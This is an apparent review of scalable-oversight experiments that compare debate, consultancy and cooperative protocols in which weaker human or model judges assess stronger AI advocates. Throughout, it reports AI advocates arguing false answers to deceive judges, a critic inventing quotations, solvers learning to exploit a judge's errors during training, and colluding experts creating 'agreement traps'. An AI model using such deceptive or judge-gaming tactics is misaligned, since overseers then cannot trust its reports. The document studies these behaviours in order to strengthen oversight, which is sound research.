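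The project used the judgements of 507 people, of whom 80 took part in a consultancy and 92 in a debate followed by the same question. After debates, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. After consultancies, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not statistically significant. Here too, many people changed their minds despite the small overall change. Eighteen abandoned a right answer and 16 abandoned a wrong one, together more than two-fifths of the group. In the debates, four people abandoned a right answer and 19 abandoned a wrong one.

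Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale after consultancies, and from 58 to 68 after debates. The consultancies are the clearest case of misplaced confidence in any of the experiments, because people left them no better informed but much more confident. That gives them less reason to look the matter up.

The evidence for debate's advantage is weaker than the two changes in accuracy suggest. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. The difference between the final accuracies, 53 right out of 92 and 39 out of 80, could be due to chance. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different part of the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them.

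Results for model judges were mixed. With no assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that judged consultancies, fell significantly after them, from 84.4% to 76.6%. It also fell after debates, from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the other models that judged debates with no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, the small open model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, and most of the rest changed little.

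Carro and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a general belief, which was either correct or wrong. After consultancies, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with a correct belief and rose from 11% to 21% with a wrong one. Both results moved towards 50%, as they would if the judge sometimes just deferred to the consultant. Debate instead moved the model slightly further towards the belief it had been given. The model was told to keep to a perspective but revise it for strong enough reasons, so the changes may partly reflect how it weighed those two instructions. Unlike the human judges, the model became a little less confident after consultancies in every condition.

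### When a lone advocate helps

The published accuracies and reversals are enough to work out *f* and *g* for each group of judges. The percentages for models with an assigned belief are rough, because few of those judges started with the less common answer.

| Judges in consultancy | Right before | Wrong answers corrected (*f*) | Right answers overturned (*g*) | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
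| People, COVID-19 claims (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*) | 61% | 46% | 31% | 60% |
| People, scientific claims (Carro and colleagues) | 51% | 41% | 44% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no assigned belief (Carro and colleagues) | 84% | 23% | 14% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, correct belief assigned (Carro and colleagues) | 92% | 44% | 22% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, wrong belief assigned (Carro and colleagues) | 11% | 20% | 73% | 21% |

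In three of the five rows, the sessions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they overturned right ones, and accuracy fell anyway. A judge who is usually right has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to fix. Setting the change in accuracy to zero shows that consultancy helps only if

*f* / *g* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

For advice to improve the accuracy of a judge that is right 50% of the time, *f* only has to exceed *g*. For Claude Sonnet 4 with no assigned belief, *f* had to be 5.4 times *g* but was only 1.7 times *g*, so the advice lowered its accuracy. In the last row, consultants talked the judge out of most of its few right answers but still improved its accuracy, because nearly all its initial answers were wrong.

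Knowing little protects a judge from losing accuracy, but it does not ensure a gain. The people in the study by Carro and colleagues started at 51% and learned nothing from their consultants, whereas judges who started in much the same position on the science-fiction stories improved by roughly 20 points. One likely reason is that the story judges saw verified quotes, and a consultant with a true answer can usually find better genuine passages than a consultant with a false one. Carro's judges had only the consultant's word. The difference might also arise because the story judges had practised, in some cases for months, or because their consultants were people or older models that may have lied less skilfully than Claude Opus 4.5.

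The even split between consultants arguing for the true answer and consultants arguing for the false one also matters a great deal. A judge who simply deferred to an adviser who is right 90% of the time would be more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4 was unassisted (84%). But on the remaining questions, a judge who has learned to defer will confidently accept the wrong answer.

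## How much accuracy an opposing debater restores

When the judge cannot read the source text, adding an opponent has usually removed 40% to 50% of the errors judges make with a lone consultant. When the judge can see all the evidence, the gain is smaller and less consistent, and some judges would have done better with no advocates. The earliest experiments with the QuALITY stories found no benefit from debate.

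### The null results of 2022

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short passages from the story. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds to judge each question. Some saw only the story, some also saw the passages both writers had picked, and some saw the arguments as well. The passages helped, but the arguments added nothing, and judges did best with only the story and passages.

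One possible reason was that the writers had worked independently, so neither had answered the other's case. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore paid new writers to attack the existing arguments. The 16 judges who had done best in a pilot answered each question twice, before and after the counter-argument stage, with up to five minutes for each answer. Judges who read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time, and abstained on the rest. With only the story and the passages, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, about 13% of answers were wrong, with or without the arguments and counter-arguments.

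Both designs lacked features that later experiments added. Judges could open the story, so they depended less on the advocates. The writers did not reply to attacks on their arguments or take questions. Neither design had a consultancy condition, and judges who saw no arguments still had passages chosen by both sides, which are a good part of what a debate provides. These null results are therefore evidence about whether written arguments help a judge who already has both sides' quotations. They leave open whether an opponent protects a judge from a lone advocate with a false answer. The narrower finding about written arguments has held up, since the model judges in the study by Khan and colleagues also did better with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments.

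### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues kept the judge from reading the story, let the debaters answer each other and added a consultancy baseline. Judges were right in 130 of 154 human debates (84%) and 71 of 96 human consultancies (74%; *p* = 0.04). The result is fragile, since one more wrong judgment in debate would have raised *p* to about 0.06 on the same test. A 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from roughly zero to 21 percentage points. The researchers also introduced consultancy partway through the study, so the comparison is only modest evidence that an opponent helps and doesn't reliably show by how much.

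Debate also did better on the other measures. Human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies 4.0, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Debaters revealed 3.5% of the story and consultants 5.8%. Consultants quoted more new text in each round, yet their judges took longer and made more mistakes. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant has to support every claim with quotes because the judge has no other reason to believe it. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility if an informed opponent fails to refute it.

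Debate also improved calibration. Judges' final confidence differed from their accuracy by 11 percentage points on average in debates and 17 in consultancies. Judges were still overconfident in debates, where they were right only 88% of the time when they said they were at least 95% sure. Skill varied widely among judges. The two best judged 36 human debates between them without a mistake, and everyone in the better half was at least 90% accurate.

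With GPT-4 as the advocate, debate's advantage disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. One reason is that GPT-4 was a poor liar when it worked alone, so an opponent had less to correct. It was also a poor opponent. On a five-point scale for how well debaters engaged with each other's arguments, judges gave GPT-4 an average of 1.6 and the human debaters 2.5. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. An opponent that doesn't answer the other side adds little beyond a second speech. But the sample is too small to show that debate had no effect. The two-point difference is uncertain by about 12 points either way, so a gain as large as the one with human debaters can't quite be ruled out.

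Khan and colleagues used model advocates, selected their arguments for persuasiveness, and found that judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. The difference was statistically significant both when judges read finished transcripts (*p* = 0.001) and when they questioned the advocates (*p* = 0.048). Model judges were right 76% of the time after debates and 54% after consultancies. Their gain was about twice as large, mainly because their accuracy after consultancies was so close to chance.

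The human judges' confidence was also more useful in debate. When judges read finished debate transcripts, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. A supervisor could accept the confident verdicts and have the rest checked further.

### How much of the gap debate closes

Whether 76% is a good result depends on how well the judge would do after reading the whole story. Khan and colleagues therefore also calculated the share of the possible improvement that each protocol achieved:

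share of the gap closed = (accuracy with the protocol − unassisted accuracy) / (accuracy with the full text − unassisted accuracy)

The model judge was right 48% of the time unassisted and 92.5% of the time when it could read the story. Debate raised its accuracy to 75.6%, closing 62% of the gap between those two figures, while consultancy closed only about 13%. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate closed about 60% of the gap. With more capable judges, debate closed more of the gap and consultancy closed less.

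The share of the accuracy gap that was closed is harder to estimate for human judges. Unassisted judges were right 60% of the time, and an earlier study found that people who read the text were right 89% of the time. Debate closed 97% of the gap between those figures, and consultancy closed 62%. But Khan and colleagues expect their own questions to be easier for informed readers, because they kept only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly. If informed readers would have scored 100%, the shares fall to 70% and 45%. The unassisted figure also comes from different questions, so these ranges are approximate.

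The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues started near 50% accuracy, and the researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was 92.5%, because some answers marked as correct were arguable or wrong. Human debate closed about 80% of the gap between these two figures, and human consultancy closed about 56%.

Fleming got similar results in a small replication, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, which ran Khan and colleagues' published code on 40 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and no selection for persuasiveness. The judge was right 82.5% of the time after debates and 85% of the time when it could read the story. It was right 97.5% of the time when a consultant argued for the right answer and 32.5% of the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one, which averages 65%. Fleming reports an average of 57.5%, which does not match those two figures.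 With so few questions, each percentage could easily be several points off.

The table compares the errors that judges made under each protocol.

| Study | Advocates | Judges | Accuracy in consultancy | Accuracy in debate | Share of consultancy errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Human | Human | 74% | 84% | about 40% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Human | 80% | 78% | none |
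| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Human | 78% | 88% | 45% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Model | 54% | 76% | 48% |
| Fleming | GPT-4-Turbo | Model | 65% | 82.5% | 50% |

All five comparisons use the same collection of stories. Four also use quotes that a program or platform checked in the same way, and the fifth, Fleming's, shares this feature because it reuses the code of Khan and colleagues. The agreement between the rows is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between five independent results would be. When people judged real-world claims, the opponent removed a smaller share of the errors. By the same calculation, the share was about a quarter for the COVID-19 claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* and about a sixth for the scientific claims used by Carro and colleagues, where the difference between debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

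### When the judge can see the evidence

Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison beyond the stories. In every type of task, their judges were more accurate on average after debates than after consultancies. On the three hidden-text tasks, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, was also more accurate with debaters than alone. But all the judges did best when they could read the article themselves.

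On the visible-evidence tasks, debate lost most of its advantage over unassisted judging. Only one of the four judges, GPT-3.5, did better with debate (*p* = 0.037), and two did better alone. Kenton and colleagues give most weight to GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, which were weaker than the debaters but not too weak to learn from them. Debate helped these two only slightly or not at all. There was also no clear difference between debate and unassisted judging on the questions with images (*p* = 0.11).

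Debate can look successful or disappointing in the same experiment, depending on the baseline. Comparing it with consultancy measures how much adding an opponent helps a judge who is already listening to an advocate, while comparing it with unassisted judging tests whether the judge should listen at all. In the study by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 judged correctly about 85% of the time before debates and 79% after them, so it would have been about six percentage points more accurate if it had ignored both debaters.

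Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time by design. A judge who believes every advocate scores 50% in consultancy, but in debate the same judge has to pick a side and scores above 50% if the true side is even slightly more convincing.

A more reliable consultant would change the comparison. The human judges in the study by Michael and colleagues were right about 88% of the time with truthful consultants and 60% of the time with dishonest ones. Suppose that consultants argued for the correct answer a fraction *q* of the time and judges responded to them in the same way. Then

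accuracy = 0.88*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*) = 0.60 + 0.28*q*

This reaches debate's 84% when *q* is about 86%. A lone adviser that was right 90% of the time would therefore give slightly better results overall than these debates did, though it would still deceive the judge in 40% of the cases where it was wrong. The overall figure may be what matters to someone choosing an adviser today, but a developer worried that training will make a model deceptive has more reason to look at the cases where the adviser is wrong. The even split gives those cases as much weight as the ones where the adviser is right.

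Unassisted judging is also a weak baseline, because scalable oversight is meant for questions that the judge can't answer alone, and model judges can answer many benchmark questions without help. These tasks therefore don't show that debate helps only when the debaters can read text that the judge can't. The human judges of COVID-19 claims and scientific claims improved on their own first answers after debates.

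### A critic who may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), no model is forced to argue for a falsehood. One model, the proposer, writes its own solution to a problem. In the debate condition, a second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether it agrees with the solution and argues for that view. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic, so it argues for a wrong answer only when it has produced one. In both conditions, a weaker model sees the problem and the same full solution, then judges whether the solution is correct.

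The researchers used 976 competitive-programming problems, in which hidden tests decide whether a program is correct. They also used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid.

Accuracy would be a misleading measure here. Qwen3.5-122B, one of the proposers, solved about 74% of the programming problems when asked directly. A judge who approved every solution from such a model would be right about 74% of the time without catching a single error. Elasky and colleagues therefore used *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones. The F1 score for one kind of verdict is

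F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the verdict "correct", a hit is a correct solution the judge approves, a false alarm is a wrong solution the judge approves, and a miss is a correct solution the judge rejects. The same formula gives a score for the verdict "incorrect", and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The judge who approves everything scores about 0.85 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.42.

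Adding the critic raised macro-F1 for three of the five model pairings. The table shows the gains in points (one point is 0.01). It also gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge itself worked through the problem, based on samples of the judges' responses.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
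| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The three large gains remain statistically significant after a correction for testing five pairings. The two null results rule out only gains larger than about three to five points.

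The first figure in the table depends heavily on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example before deciding. When the researchers removed these and similar instructions, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.77 in consultancy but only from 0.83 to 0.85 in debate. This reduced debate's advantage to 7.3 points, so about half of the original gain came from a prompt that made the judge worse at assessing a lone proposer. The paper therefore gives a range of 7 to 16 points.

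These three judges also did clearly better with a critic than with no advocate, unlike most of the judges in the study by Kenton and colleagues. Reading the critic's opening view along with the solution raised their macro-F1 by 14 to 19 points over seeing the solution alone. Later speeches added little to that gain.

Debate improved judges' accuracy mainly by leading them to approve fewer wrong solutions. On the three successful pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions in debate than in consultancy, and rejected about the same share of correct ones. A lone proposer's explanation made judges more willing to approve a solution whether or not it was right. In debate, the critic could give a specific reason for doubt, such as an input on which the program fails. Claude Opus 4.5 was a partial exception because it tended to reject correct solutions on its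 own, and the critic's opening mainly persuaded it to accept more of them.

### What the critic and the judge each need

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split between the pairings to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony.

The critic's decisions to agree or disagree were scored and compared with the verdicts of a judge who saw only the problem and the solution. The critic scored well above this judge on the three pairings where debate helped, slightly below it on the gpt-oss pairing, and only 0.7 points above it on the smaller Qwen pairing. Where debate helped, judges who heard the critic scored within three points of it, so they had gained most of its ability to spot errors.

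Simpler comparisons of ability don't predict whether criticism helps. Every proposer model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the two whose criticism did not help. It is also not enough for the advocates to be better at the task than the judge. The smaller Qwen pairing gained nothing, although the advocate model solved 65% of the problems and the judge 52%. The larger Qwen pairing gained a great deal, although the difference was smaller, at 74% and 65%.

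The evidence for the second condition is less direct. Both judges that failed to benefit checked much less for themselves once a critic had spoken. But their critics were no better than they were, so more checking might not have helped. None of the five pairings combines a good critic with a judge that ignores the substance of its criticism. Kenton and colleagues found something close to that combination when they read 12 debates about formal logic that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the real flaw, but the judge couldn't follow the refutation.

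Elasky and colleagues present their rule as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. The pairings that gained were also the most capable, so general ability might explain the pattern. The researchers also tested only programming and puzzles, where they can establish which solutions are correct.

The two conditions fit the earlier results. In a hidden-text task, only the advocates can read the story, which gives them the necessary advantage, and verified quotes reduce how much the judge has to check. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates between copies of itself and could see the evidence, the debaters had no such advantage. Gemma 7B may have been unable to check what stronger models told it. Elasky and colleagues caution that their comparison of critic and judge does not apply directly to debates with assigned answers, so this explanation of the older experiments is plausible but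 untested.

The best evidence that the critic's advantage matters comes from a test that changed only the judge. Elasky and colleagues had Qwen3.5-122B judge its own programming transcripts in place of Qwen3.5-35B. With the stronger judge, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 after consultancies but stayed almost unchanged after debates, at 0.84. The gain from having a critic shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge could find on its own most of the errors that the weaker one caught only with the critic's help.

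## Whether the gain comes from hearing both sides or from rebuttal

Adding an opponent changes several things at once, and most of the measured gain doesn't seem to depend on advocates answering each other's arguments. The 2018 proposal, however, relied on refutation, since its central claim was that a lie is harder to tell than to refute.

### Four things an opponent can add

Suppose that a museum wants to know whether a painting of a harbour dates from 1690 or 1740. An adviser argues for 1690 and produces a letter from that year, in which a collector mentions buying a view of the harbour. An opponent could add any of these:

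- *A case for the other answer.* A bill from 1740 charges a merchant for a harbour view.
- *A side-by-side comparison.* With both documents on the table, the museum notices that the bill gives the painting's exact dimensions and the letter gives none.
- *A critique of the first answer.* The sky contains Prussian blue, a pigment that nobody made before about 1706.
- *A reply to the first argument.* Further down, the letter describes the collector's picture as a painting on copper, and this one is on canvas.

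Each of these can occur without the others. If two curators each read one document and the museum took the more confident curator's date, the museum would have a case for each answer but would not have compared them. One adviser could present both documents, so the museum could compare them without an opponent being involved. A chemist could report the pigment without knowing that either document exists. An archivist could explain the letter without having an opinion about the date.

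Only the archivist, who gives a rebuttal, needs to know what the first adviser argued, so an experimenter can remove rebuttal while keeping the other three. Critiques are harder to isolate because, when there are only two possible answers, a reason to reject one is also a reason to accept the other.

### From one consultant to two debaters

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) separated several of these contributions. They trained two versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to argue about the QuALITY stories. One learned to debate, and the other learned to persuade a judge without an opponent. The judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model they had trained on human verdicts from earlier studies, and it could not see the story or ask questions. Each advocate gave two speeches, and debaters read each other's first speech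 before writing their second.

The researchers compared debate with three kinds of consultancy on 433 questions. In *ensembled consultancy*, the judge reads a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two verdicts. In *double consultancy*, the judge reads the same two consultants together. The table also divides the questions by difficulty. The easier questions, about two-thirds of the total, are those on which an early version of the debater chose to defend the correct answer.

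| Protocol | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Ensembled consultancy is four points more accurate than single consultancy, even though it shows the judge no new kind of speech. Suppose the judge puts 80% on answer A after reading A's consultant, and 60% on answer B after reading B's, which leaves 40% on A. If the two verdicts are scored separately, one is right and the other is wrong, whichever answer is true. The ensemble averages the two probabilities for A, (80% + 40%)/2 = 60%, and chooses A.

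If the separate verdicts favour the same answer, the average favours it too. The ensemble can therefore do better only on questions where the judge believed both consultants or neither. If these make up a share *m* of the questions, and the average picks the right answer on a share *r* of them, then

gain = *m*(*r* − ½)

A judge who contradicted itself on 40% of the questions, for example, would gain four points if the average settled 60% of those correctly. The ensemble adds knowledge of how strong the other case is. In single consultancy the judge has to guess this, and is instructed to do so by considering whether the consultant would have had better arguments if the consultant's answer were true.

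The next three points come from comparison, since a judge who reads both consultants together can weigh one side's quotes directly against the other's.

The last two points are harder to interpret because debaters can reply to each other and also trained against an opponent, whereas the consultants in all three other protocols trained to persuade a judge without one. Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained further models to give only one speech. Nobody can reply in a one-speech debate, so it differs from one-speech double consultancy only in how the speakers trained.

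Judges were as accurate after one-speech debates as after two-speech debates, and the debate-trained models kept an advantage over the consultants even when the debaters could not reply to each other. At the start of training, judges were equally accurate with debaters and consultants. In the second half of training, they were more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, although the difference from the final consultant was not statistically significant. Training against an opponent could therefore account for all of the last step.

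The researchers conclude that explicit refutation does not yet seem to affect the judge's decisions in this setting. Seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate appear when the judge hears both advocates but neither advocate has heard the other. They attribute the rest to training, since an opponent's speech may expose tactics, such as repetition or unsupported claims, that would work on a judge who heard only one side.

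These figures can't show how much critiques help the judge, because the judge could read them even in single consultancy. The consultants knew both answers and were instructed to attack the one they weren't defending. In the table, debate led double consultancy by only 0.3 points on the easier questions but by 3.7 on the harder ones. Rebuttal may help more when the opening arguments don't settle the question, but the difference in training could produce the same pattern.

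Extra rounds also added little in other experiments. Khan and colleagues found no higher accuracy after three rounds than after one, and Kenton and colleagues reported in 2024 that changing the number of turns had little effect across their nine tasks. The null results of 2022 are consistent with this, since adding written counter-arguments did not help people judge the stories.

### A critic's opening and a second consultant

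Rebuttals also added almost nothing in the programming and puzzle experiments by Elasky and colleagues. They compared full debates with a version in which the judge saw only the proposed solution and the critic's opening. On the three pairings of models where debate had helped, the judge gave the same verdict both ways in 94% to 99% of cases. For the largest programming pairing, macro-F1 was 0.85 with the opening alone and 0.83 with the full debate.

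The judge sometimes reached a worse verdict after the later speeches than after the opening. The researchers examined programming debates in which the judge accepted a solution after the opening but rejected it after the full debate, even though both debaters considered it correct. In these debates, the judge often invented its own counterexample and made arithmetic mistakes while working through it.

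This test removes rebuttals but keeps the critic's objections to the solution, which correspond to the chemist's contribution in the museum example. The shorter version has no response to the proposer's later defence, but the judge evidently didn't need one once it had a specific fault to check.

The opening might have helped simply because a second model had worked on the problem. To test this, Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second consultant, who wrote and defended a separate solution without seeing the first. The judge gave a verdict on each solution. For the larger Qwen pairing, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 with one consultant to 0.717 with two, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.24). For the smaller pairing, it fell from 0.694 to 0.638 (*p* = 0.003). These experiments were preliminary and covered only programming problems.

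This is compatible with the success of double consultancy on the stories, because the added consultant there had a different job. Arnesen and colleagues always assigned it the opposite answer, and exactly one of the two answers was correct, so good evidence for one side counted against the other. They also instructed each consultant to attack the other's answer.

The two consultants' solutions may both be right or both be wrong. The larger Qwen model solves about 74% of the problems, so if its two attempts were independent, both would be right 55% of the time and both wrong 7% of the time. In those 62% of cases, comparing the solutions could not separate a correct one from an incorrect one. The true share is probably higher, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems. Even when only one solution is right, neither consultant has looked for a fault in the other's work.

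Together, the two studies suggest that a second advocate helps when it gives the judge a reason to doubt the first answer, either by arguing for an incompatible answer or by finding a fault in the first. It often doesn't need to hear the first advocate's defence to do this.

### Letting the experts change their minds

Advocates could also use each other's arguments to correct themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a cooperative protocol alongside debate and double consultancy. They used multiple-choice questions from three expert-level datasets and kept 620 cases in which two models had given different answers, one of them correct. The experts were either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 or the open models GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

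In double consultancy, each expert developed its argument over five turns without seeing the other's. In debate, the experts read each other's arguments for five turns but had to keep defending their original answers. In the cooperative protocol, *disagreement resolution*, each expert looked for the specific points where the two disagreed, decided who had the better argument on each, and could then adopt the other's answer. The exchange ended when they agreed or after five turns, and the judge gave a final verdict.

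| Experts | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Stronger expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

The paper says that the two interactive protocols generally beat double consultancy, but its figures don't support this for debate. Judges were more accurate after double consultancy than after debate in 8 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set. Because exactly one expert was right each time, a judge who picked an expert at random would have scored 50%, about the same as the average after debate. Letting the experts reply to each other did not help these judges and may have hurt them.

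However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replies. Debaters had at most 150 words per argument. The double consultants instead followed a sequence of prompts that had them repair weaknesses in their own case, address a sceptical judge and then explain the answer simply. The judge's instructions also differed. Better preparation might explain part of double consultancy's lead.

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations and double consultancy in 9. The exchange between experts therefore seems to have helped mainly the experts themselves. Each pair reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini accepted almost every agreed answer, so it was rarely deciding between two sides, and the result depended mostly on which expert gave way.

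If the weaker expert just deferred to the stronger one, accuracy would rise even if they exchanged no useful reasons. To check this, Jiang and colleagues selected a smaller set of questions on which each expert was right about half the time. Their 12 results average about 59% accuracy for disagreement resolution and 42% for debate. In disagreement resolution, the experts evidently moved towards the truth somewhat more often than away from it. On the original questions, though, someone who knew which expert was generally stronger would have done slightly better by accepting its answers than by running any of the three protocols.

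The protocol also assumes that the experts are trying to find the truth. If both settle on the wrong answer, which the researchers call an "agreement trap", the judge sees no opposing case. Two dishonest experts could cause this deliberately. The judge would then be in much the same position as with a lone consultant, except that the experts' apparent agreement might make the false answer more convincing.

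### What only a reply can expose

None of these experiments shows that a good rebuttal is useless. The debaters that Arnesen and colleagues trained were small models, and their replies could be formulaic. In one published debate, about why a family in a story is travelling, each debater opens its second speech by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words. Either side can make that accusation whichever answer is right, so it does little to help the judge decide. Human debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues engaged with each other more than GPT-4 did, and the debate about Pashkov's invoice depended on evidence that came in a later round.

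The stories may also be a poor test of whether rebuttal helps. If the honest side's verified quotes are convincing enough, nobody has to explain what is wrong with the other side's argument.

A puzzle that Jiang and colleagues publish in full illustrates this. The task is to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once, and to identify the correct intermediate result. The answer is 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o, defending the answer 6, suggested multiplying 3 by 7 and adding 3, which gives 24 but uses only three of the numbers. In the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 pointed this out in the fourth round, and the judge repeated the objection when explaining its verdict.

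GPT-4o proposed the same faulty sum in the double consultancy, where Claude never saw it. The judge mentioned calculation errors without identifying them and called the validity of the intermediate results debatable. The judge still chose 3/7 because Claude had presented a complete solution. Claude's reply in the debate gave the judge a much better reason for the same verdict.

A reply matters more when the honest side can't win just by presenting its own case. Suppose a dishonest advocate can choose among 20 equally plausible false claims, and the opponent has room to address two. An opponent who speaks without hearing the claim has a one-in-ten chance of covering it, while one who speaks afterwards only has to address the claim that was made. This advantage disappears in the last round if both sides speak at once, because nobody can answer a false claim made there. In the two-speech debates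 of Arnesen and colleagues, debaters could therefore reply to the openings but not to anything new in the second speeches.

Letting one side speak last would close that gap, but the judge may then favour that side because of its position. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each round at the same time because earlier work had found that a judge may favour whoever speaks second. A reply can therefore persuade partly because it comes last, even when the advocate giving it is dishonest.

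### Replies during training

Rebuttal could also shape how advocates learn to argue, even if it rarely changes a verdict on finished transcripts. Elasky and colleagues did no training, so they leave this possibility open. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested it on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one model both to write solutions and to criticise them, with a smaller model as the judge. The judge did not learn, so the model could gradually discover arguments that exploited the judge's errors.

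Comparison alone gave no protection against this. When the judge saw two solutions side by side, with no critique, the model learned to exploit it faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. The two solutions came from separate attempts by the same model, so, as with the second programming consultant, both could be right or both wrong, and neither addressed the other's faults. Preliminary debates with a critic that did not train alongside the solver also did no better than training without a critic. Both results suggest that while the solver is being trained, the judge needs a critic that keeps adapting to the solver's arguments.

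Letting the solver answer the critique made no difference with the standard judge, which was already performing well. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. Seeing a critique still helped this judge tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and also seeing the solver's reply helped further. With the reply, the weakened judge supported nearly the same solution accuracy as the standard judge did with a critique alone.

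The critic's behaviour may explain this, because when facing the weakened judge it often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. A solver with a correct solution makes its case before seeing the critic's claims, so it can correct false ones only in a reply. The solver learned to fill its replies with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic, which isn't good argument, but the judge still paid closer attention to the mathematics when it saw the replies.

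Weak judges don't always benefit from more argument. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, Jiang and colleagues found that the weakest judges did about six points better when the experts resolved their disagreement than when they debated, while stronger judges did about three points better with debate. Those weak judges had to choose between two experts on graduate-level questions, while the weakened mathematics judge had to assess a single solution and the objections to it. A judge who could not follow five rounds of argument about quantum chemistry may still be able to use a reply that points to one line of a calculation.

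## Whether the judge's own questions can replace an opponent

An opponent helps largely by giving the judge reasons for doubt that the first advocate left out. A judge could try to get these by asking questions. In a hidden-text task, the consultant has read the whole story and the judge can trust verified quotes, so a judge who suspects a gap can demand the missing passage. If the consultant refuses, the judge has a reason for doubt. If this worked well, the second advocate would be unnecessary. Michael and colleagues let judges ask questions partly because this made consultancy a stronger and more realistic baseline.

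The judge has to know what to ask for. A judge who has never heard of the stolen car in "The Cool War" can't ask what Pashkov left in it. The judge can ask more broadly whether anything in the story supports the other answer, but a dishonest consultant can say no, and an honest one may say no too.

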